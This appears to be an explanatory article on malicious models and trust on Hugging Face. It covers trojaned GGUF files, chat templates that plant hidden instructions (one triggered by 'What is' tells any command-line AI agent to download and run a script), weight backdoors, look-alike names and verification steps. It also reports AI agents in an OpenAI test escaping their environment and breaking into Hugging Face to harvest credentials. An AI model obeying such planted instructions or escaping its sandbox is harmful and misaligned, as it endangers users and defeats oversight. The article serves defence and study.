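One account, Mir2k, offered altered copies of two language models, Qwen3.5-9B and Inkling 2 Mini. Both worked normally, but each file contained a Windows trojan in a part that programs for running models never read. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, spy through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

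The attacker uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with ordinary chat templates and replaced the templates on 26 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command that would start the trojan if the user ran it. Anyone who chatted with the model before 26 November would have noticed nothing wrong. A team can avoid such a change by keeping the exact file it has checked, but KIberblick points out that an unchanged file may have been harmful from the start.

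Mir2k also created 12 empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The attacker may have planned to fill them when the genuine models came out.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, advertised for cybersecurity work. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a hidden, fake system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

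The instruction is in the template, so replacing the template removes it. To the user, though, it would look like a backdoor in the weights, because a particular phrase switches on hidden behaviour. Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, but Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker combining them with a program hidden in the same file and activating the template later.

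ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. File size may be one reason. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face, according to its documentation, scans only files under 2 GB for viruses, and a model with nine billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight.

All five repositories were still online when Düzgün's report appeared on 27 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day for breaching its content policy. On 29 November, another copy of one timdedid model was still available from the model library of Ollama, a program for running language models locally.

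### One in 45,000, and why the true rate is higher

The scan covered 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, according to Faisal, so the rate of malicious ones was

5 / 226,310 ≈ 1 / 45,000

This is a lower bound on the share of harmful uploads, because Düzgün looked only for malicious chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files. Düzgün would not have counted a repository whose only fault was malicious Python code, like the fake Qwen2 models, or a backdoor in the weights.

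The scan also recorded only what was online on one day, two days after Hugging Face had disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories. If malicious uploads stayed online for a week on average, a year's uploads would be about 52 times the number present on any given day. The rate is also imprecise because all five repositories came from two attackers, so one more active account could have doubled it.

Malicious uploads can be much more common among hosted apps. On 1 December, JFrog reported 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces that advertised fake cheats for computer games and led visitors towards malware, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). That is roughly one in 290 of the site's apps, which number about a million. These Spaces were ordinary web pages and needed no AI model. The same accounts held 201 model repositories, some containing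 the same pages and others empty. A count of malicious GGUF files would miss both the Spaces and these repositories.

### Why a download is not an infection

In all three campaigns, the attack worked only if the user or the user's software did something more after downloading the files. The table separates Düzgün's two accounts because their attacks worked differently.

| Campaign | Downloads | What else had to happen | Evidence of infections |
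|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 models | Over 32,000 | The server's owner allowed the model's Python code to run | Nine machines seen mining; about $5,000 received |
| AI agent's fake models | Not reported | The user allowed Python code or loaded an unsafe file | Only the agent's own machine |
| Mir2k | 1,946 | The user ran a command printed by the model | Unknown |
| timdedid | 482 | An AI agent obeyed the hidden instruction and had permission to run commands | Unknown |

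People who downloaded Mir2k's models before 26 November received the trojan without the template containing the instruction for users to start it. The download counter for the five GGUF repositories rose from 2,428 on 27 November to 2,807 on 28 November, and some of the increase may have come from researchers investigating Düzgün's report.

Düzgün counts the 2,428 downloads as "2400+ Victims" in the report's title, but acknowledges in the text that the site counts downloads rather than people. The number of affected users could be higher than the number of downloads, though Düzgün concludes that it can't be, because a company can download a file once and copy it to many computers. The Ollama copy was also downloaded another 173 times.

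### Popularity as a sign of safety

Most models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so qwen2-tiny, with 28,412, would have looked like one of the more trusted models on the site. A high count can mean that many people have tried a model without complaint, but an attacker can also inflate the count.

HiddenLayer, a security company, found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that installed password-stealing malware. The fake had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. According to Claw Times, nearly all the accounts that liked it appear to have been generated automatically, and the download count may also have been inflated.

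The accounts behind the fake game cheats did something similar on GitHub, giving one another about 340,000 stars, or roughly 200 per repository. Some of the campaign's Hugging Face accounts were older ones that the attackers appear to have hijacked. An account's age is therefore imperfect evidence too, though a brand-new account like Mir2k's is a reason for caution.

### "Uncensored" models as bait

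All five malicious GGUF repositories offered "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. The original developer rarely publishes such a version, so anyone who wants one usually has to trust an unknown uploader. A user who expects the model to behave strangely may also be slower to question an odd reply.

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Five malicious repositories among 6,500 would be one in 1,300, a far higher rate than for GGUF repositories in general. This comparison is rough because the counts come from different months and many uncensored models lack the tags. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 uncensored models by tracing fine-tuning, merging and shared datasets instead of relying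 on labels. Nearly all of these models may be what their uploaders claim.

A separate dispute is whether Hugging Face should host models that no longer refuse requests. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses requests can do these things, but its maker may have designed it for another purpose. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of the language model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Other models from the same uploader remained, including another abliterated GLM-5.3, and the company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had treated them differently.

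Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but thinks distributing ready-made versions without them to everyone creates an obvious risk. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test, complied with every harmful request after its restrictions were removed.

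Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing these restrictions, argues that most demand comes from legitimate research. Woodward agrees that security professionals can use such models to investigate flaws (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish abliteration, would prefer ways to customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

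These arguments are about what an uncensored model can do when it works as advertised. A ban would remove this kind of bait from Hugging Face, but it might also send people to sites that check uploads less carefully.

### Would anyone notice a backdoor in the weights?

Reading only a model's safetensors weights, as described earlier for extracting a task vector, would have protected users from all three campaigns. The malicious code and templates were elsewhere in the repositories, and the safetensors library rejects files with extra data after the weights. Reading only the weights wouldn't have protected users from a poisoned task vector.

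These reports don't describe such a backdoor, but that is weak evidence that attackers don't use them, because the investigators' methods were unlikely to reveal one. Pluto Security followed leftover backup files, and JFrog had the data that the agent leaked. 自由時報's *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026) explains that Düzgün's scanning tool can check a model without downloading all of it. That makes it practical to search a collection of 2.56 petabytes, but the tool doesn't test how the weights make a model behave.

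Malware leaves evidence that an investigator can recognise, such as an unfamiliar program, a connection to a strange server or a payment to a wallet, but a backdoor in an image classifier may leave only a wrong answer. If a model mistakes one traffic sign for another, its owner will probably assume it is an ordinary error. To identify a backdoor, an investigator would need the exact version of the model and the picture that caused the mistake, and would have to show that a pattern in the picture reliably produces the same wrong answer. Even that wouldn't prove intent, since some patterns also cause errors in models without a backdoor. If the model is a merge, the investigator would also have to work out which component was responsible.

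Scanning every model would again raise many false alarms. If backdoored weights were as rare as the malicious GGUF files, a detector as accurate as Bulut's would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each real backdoor it found.

Attackers may also have less reason to use weight backdoors. Mining software starts earning money as soon as it runs, and stolen passwords are useful wherever the victim is. To profit from a backdoor in a classifier, the attacker has to learn which product uses the model, send that product an input containing the trigger, and benefit from the wrong answer. Such attacks could therefore be rare, but they could also be going unnoticed. The cases found so far fit either explanation.

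## Studies of trust: who made a model, and what developers check before using it

A user who can't rule out a backdoor by testing has to rely partly on knowing who made the model. That is hard to establish on a public hub, because account names can change hands and uploaders write their own descriptions. Developers also seem to check very little. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 817 public projects that refer to models a scanner had flagged. None of the recurring patterns in the projects' code included a check of where the model came from or whether anyone had changed it.

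### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen and colleagues started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI listed as unsafe in January 2026. They searched for each model's exact name in public code on GitHub and in Hugging Face Spaces, and used the base_model tag to find models fine-tuned from it.

| Where the flagged models turned up | Number of flagged models | Extent |
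|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that also publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Parents of fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. Protect AI warns about files that may run code when a program loads them, suspicious operations that run when someone uses the model, and backdoors built into a network's structure. Nguyen and colleagues compared the warnings for 289 of the models with the code that loaded the files. Of these models, 237 had a warning about loading, 59 had one about use (a few had both), and none had one about a backdoor.

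The paper goes too far in calling flagged models "confirmed malicious artifacts". A loading warning often means that a pickle file imports a function the scanner classes as risky, and harmless models import such functions too. One of the flagged models is YOLO11, in the account of its developer, Ultralytics. ModelScan, the open-source scanner behind Protect AI's database, also flagged 16 of the 252 harmless models in the PickleBall tests.

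The flagged model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The second is a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Only four of its 24 fine-tuned derivatives use safetensors.

Nguyen and colleagues present the 419 derivatives as a way for the danger to spread, but whether it spreads depends on the kind of danger. Saving a fine-tuned model writes its weights to a new file. Malicious instructions in the parent's pickle file normally don't pass into that file, although they may already have run on the fine-tuner's computer. A backdoor in the weights can pass to a derivative, but the scanner didn't check for backdoors. The count is better evidence of how many people loaded a flagged file than of how many dangerous models they produced.

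The GitHub figures could overstate or understate use. A model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone ran it, and many repositories may be abandoned experiments. But the search missed private company code and programs that assemble a model's name while running. Nguyen and colleagues think their totals are probably a lower bound on exposure, and they don't claim that anyone exploited the models.

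### What the loading code checks

To see how developers load these models, the group took 1,156 Python files from the 817 projects, leaving out test files. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same placeholder, turned each program into a graph of how its data moves, and searched the graphs for structures that recur around the placeholder. After removing duplicates they had 195 patterns, which fall into four groups:

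- The program passes the model's name straight to a loading function.
- The program stores the name in a variable first.
- The name goes through a function that the developer wrote.
- The program loads the model only if some condition holds.

The conditions in the last group concerned practical matters, such as whether the computer already had a copy of the file, rather than security. None of the patterns included comparing the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) with a known value or verifying a signature.

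Developers may check models in ways these results don't show. The search kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software library, so a rare check wouldn't have appeared. A company might also inspect a model once, before anyone writes the program that loads it. The sample includes only projects that refer to a flagged model. It leaves out developers who saw the warning and chose another model, so it probably makes developers in general look less careful than they are.

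Nguyen and colleagues also examined 554 places where a program loads a flagged file, and judged 553 of them unsafe. That figure seems too high, because they count a missing safety setting as unsafe even where the library turns it on by default. The 553 include 16 programs that load Keras models and leave safe mode unset, which Digregorio and colleagues note is on by default. A PyTorch program that doesn't specify the restricted loader may be safe or unsafe, depending on the installed version. The clearest cases of unsafe loading are 48 places where the developer had explicitly allowed the model's own code to run.

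Tools for ordinary software packages can record each package's hash and warn developers when one has a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues found that equivalent tools for models either don't exist or are immature, so a warning on a model's Hugging Face page never reaches a program that downloads the model by name. They suggest that the download function itself should warn the user or ask for approval.

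### Look-alike names and abandoned accounts

A model's name on Hugging Face has two parts, the account and the model, as in "some-lab/clip-cifar10". Account names are unique, but anyone can choose one that looks similar to an existing name. In 2025, researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded. They found 1,574 possible imitations, about one in 650, and judged 10.4% of these suspicious or harmful. They also found 302 organisation accounts with imitative names, and 4.8% of these were explicitly malicious.

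Most of the similar names were probably innocent, since people often name a derivative after its parent. The search used only the top 100 models for comparison, so it could also have missed imitations of less popular ones. A fake can also deceive people without a misspelt name if the rest of the page is convincing. The false copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter came from an account called "Open-OSS" and reproduced the genuine model card almost word for word, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*.

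Even the correct name can lead to the wrong model, because when someone deletes a Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways an attacker could use this.

Suppose "some-lab" deletes its account. Programs that load "some-lab/clip-cifar10" stop working, and their owners may notice. If a stranger then registers the account name and uploads a model named "clip-cifar10", the programs work again but load the stranger's file.

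A stranger's takeover of a model's name is harder to notice if the lab first transfers the model to another account, perhaps after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new owner, so programs that use the old name keep working. If the lab later deletes its old account and a stranger recreates the old name, the redirect stops and those programs receive the stranger's model without interruption.

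Saraf and Balassiano tested such takeovers on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both catalogues listed models whose authors no longer had accounts. For each test, the researchers registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access, and both services ran the code. The researchers gained access to an isolated container with limited reach on Vertex AI, and to the permissions of the computer running the model on Azure. They removed the code afterwards.

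They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks every day for models whose authors have disappeared. But they also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to names anyone could claim. Kaggle also listed models whose authors had disappeared, and Digregorio and colleagues note that it doesn't publicly document any malware scanning of the models users upload.

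Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific version of a model. Each version has an identifier, called a commit hash, calculated from the repository's contents and history. A stranger who recreates the account can't reproduce the old identifier with different files, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a private copy of important models in case the owner deletes the requested version.

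### Testing whether a model comes from its stated base

The base_model tag is only the uploader's claim, but anyone with both sets of weights can test it. Take one layer's weight matrix from the stated base and the matching one from the downloaded model, and write each as a long list of numbers, w and u. Their cosine similarity is

cos(w, u) = (w · u) / (‖w‖ ‖u‖)

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. If the change is a tenth as long as w and at right angles to it, the similarity is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995.

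Two networks trained from separate random starts should score close to zero, because their neurons are in different orders. A typical matrix in CLIP's ViT-B encoders is 768 by 768, and two random matrices of that size typically have a similarity of about 1/768, or 0.0013. This is so far below 0.995 that the test result is rarely hard to interpret. The test should use the large matrices, since some smaller sets of weights start at the same value in every network and look alike even in unrelated ones.

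A shuffling test gives the result a known error rate. The user randomly reorders the neurons in one of the base's hidden layers 99 times and calculates the similarity each time. If the two networks started from separate random weights, every order is equally likely to score highest, so the original order has only a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. With 999 shuffles, the chance of wrongly declaring two unrelated models to be relatives is 1 in 1,000.

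There is no such formula for how often the test misses real relatives. It may miss a model if very long training has moved the weights far from the base. An uploader can also hide a model's origin by reordering its neurons, which leaves its answers unchanged. Reordering would be a serious problem for someone investigating a breach of licence, but it matters less to someone who wants a task vector, because subtracting the base from a reordered model gives a useless result and the user should reject the model anyway.

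A high similarity proves that two models are related, but not that one is the other's immediate parent. In the earlier example, C is a fine-tune of B, which is a fine-tune of A, so C will still resemble A. A user who suspects that B was an intermediate step and has its weights can compare C − A with B − A. If the two rounds of training changed the weights by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, the similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. But task vectors from separate fine-tunes on the same data can also be similar. Pawlak and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.54 between ordinary task vectors for ImageNet-100, so a value of 0.71 would be a reason to ask the uploader but would not prove that C was built from B.

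None of these comparisons reveals a backdoor. If an attacker fine-tunes the real base model on poisoned data, the result is still descended from that base, so it passes the comparisons.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets users check who published a file without trusting the site that delivers it. For a model, it works like this:

1. The publisher calculates a hash of every file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
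2. The publisher lists the file names and hashes, and signs the list with a private key that only they hold.
3. The user calculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.
4. The user checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the list or signed it with a different key.
5. The user confirms that the public key really belongs to the publisher.

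The last step, confirming that the key belongs to the publisher, is the hardest. An impostor can sign a fake model with their own key, and the signature check will still pass. The user needs to get the key from somewhere the impostor doesn't control, such as the publisher's website, or rely on a certificate from a trusted organisation that links the key to a company or email address.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed these exact files, but not that the weights are harmless. If the BadTV attacker signed a poisoned CIFAR-10 model, every signature check would succeed. A publisher can also sign a statement about the base model and training data, but the statement is only as reliable as the person who signs it. Signing does offer accountability, because a publisher can't easily deny having released a file that carries their signature.

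Signatures also don't carry over to a merged model, because subtracting, scaling and adding weights produces new weights that no uploader has signed. Someone who publishes a merged model can sign it and list the hashes of the models used to make it, so that users can trace a bad component later.

Developers can already sign models, but checking signatures isn't yet routine. As Nguyen and colleagues recount, Meiklejohn and others argued in 2025 that models need signing and verifiable records of origin, as software packages do. In 2026, Nguyen's group still described the tools for this as missing or immature. They write that no mechanism ties a model's name to a verified hash. This is slightly too strong, since a developer can tie the name to particular contents by requesting a fixed version. However, the developer has to remember to do this, and it doesn't show who made the contents.

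### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Most of these checks rely on the hub delivering what the uploader published. In July 2026, AI agents from an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages.

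According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in with a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the company's computers through a dataset loader and a template in a settings file. Code and templates that come with a download can therefore endanger the hub as well as its users. From that computer, the agents collected passwords and keys, and over a weekend they moved into several internal server clusters. They gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use.

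Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered any public model, dataset or Space. In its disclosure, the company made a stronger claim about its software packages and container images, which it described as "verified clean". The finding about public models is still reassuring, since replacing files would normally leave traces. The company reached its conclusions about the attack partly by having a language model analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions.

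In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach similarly points out that although the company found no unauthorised change that had reached users through its software, the agents may still have been able to make one. The company's finding that the agents wrote nothing to its databases applies only to the computers it examined.

If an intruder replaced a model, a hash on the model's page would be little help, because someone who controls the site can change both the file and the displayed hash. A hash the user recorded before the break-in would reveal the change. A signature would also reveal it if the publisher kept the private key off the hub and the user got the public key from elsewhere.

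An intruder might instead steal a publisher's access token, a password that lets programs upload files, and release a poisoned update from the real account. The update would look like an ordinary new version, but users who had set their code to load a specific earlier version wouldn't receive it. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their tokens after the break-in.

### A worked check: a CIFAR-10 task vector for CLIP

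Suppose someone uses OpenAI's ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and wants a task vector for CIFAR-10 from a hub. They will add it to a model that already contains a vector for traffic signs.

Developers start by choosing a publisher. They look for a research group that describes the model in a paper or on its own website, and follow the link from there instead of searching the hub for "CLIP CIFAR-10". They read the account name letter by letter, and if the link redirects to a different account, they find out why. They pay little attention to download counts, which attackers can inflate.

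Next they copy the identifier of the current version, download only that version's safetensors weights, and save the file with its hash. If the group has signed the model, they verify the signature with a key from the group's website. They should expect to skip the signature check for most models.

They then check that the model was fine-tuned from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 checkpoint. The names and shapes of the image encoder's arrays should match those in OpenAI's file. The large matrices should have a similarity close to 1 with OpenAI's and close to 0 with those of another ViT-B/16 checkpoint, such as one trained on LAION-2B. The comparison with a second checkpoint guards against mistakes in the user's own program. If the model has an extra output layer for the ten classes, they leave it out.

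Before merging, they add the vector to a clean copy of CLIP and measure accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. CLIP alone gets more than 90% right, and a clean vector in the BadTV experiments reached 98.72%, so a result of 92% would suggest a faulty vector. A high score doesn't rule out a backdoor, however. The BadNets version of BadTV scored 97.68%, and a user without a clean vector trained in the same way can't tell whether a one-point difference comes from a backdoor or from slightly different training.

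After merging, the developers test the model on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and some unrelated pictures, with and without the new vector. They keep the vector and its scaling factor in case they need to subtract it later.

| Step | What it rules out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the publisher | Most look-alike accounts | A careless or dishonest publisher, or a hijacked account |
| Fix the version | Later changes and reused account names | A version that was harmful from the start |
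| Take only safetensors | Code in pickle files, scripts and templates | A backdoor in the weights |
| Verify the signature | Changes by the hub or an intruder after signing | A harmful model that the publisher signed, or a stolen key |
| Confirm the base | A vector for the wrong checkpoint | Poisoned training from the right checkpoint, or an undeclared intermediate model |
| Test before merging | A vector that doesn't do its advertised task | Behaviour that needs an unknown trigger |
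| Test after merging | Visible damage to the user's other tasks | A hidden trigger, including one that works only after merging |

A backdoor in the weights could survive every step. The user can lower that risk with a detector that examines the weights, but existing detectors have worked mainly on simple attacks.

For CIFAR-10, making the vector themselves is a better option for the user, because the dataset is public. The typical CLIP fine-tuning recipe of 2,000 steps with 128 images each amounts to about five passes through the 50,000 training images, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train CLIP. The user would then have to trust only the dataset, the base model and their own software. Downloading a stranger's vector makes more sense when the stranger had data the user can't get, such as hospital scans, but without that data the user also has less to test the vector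 with.
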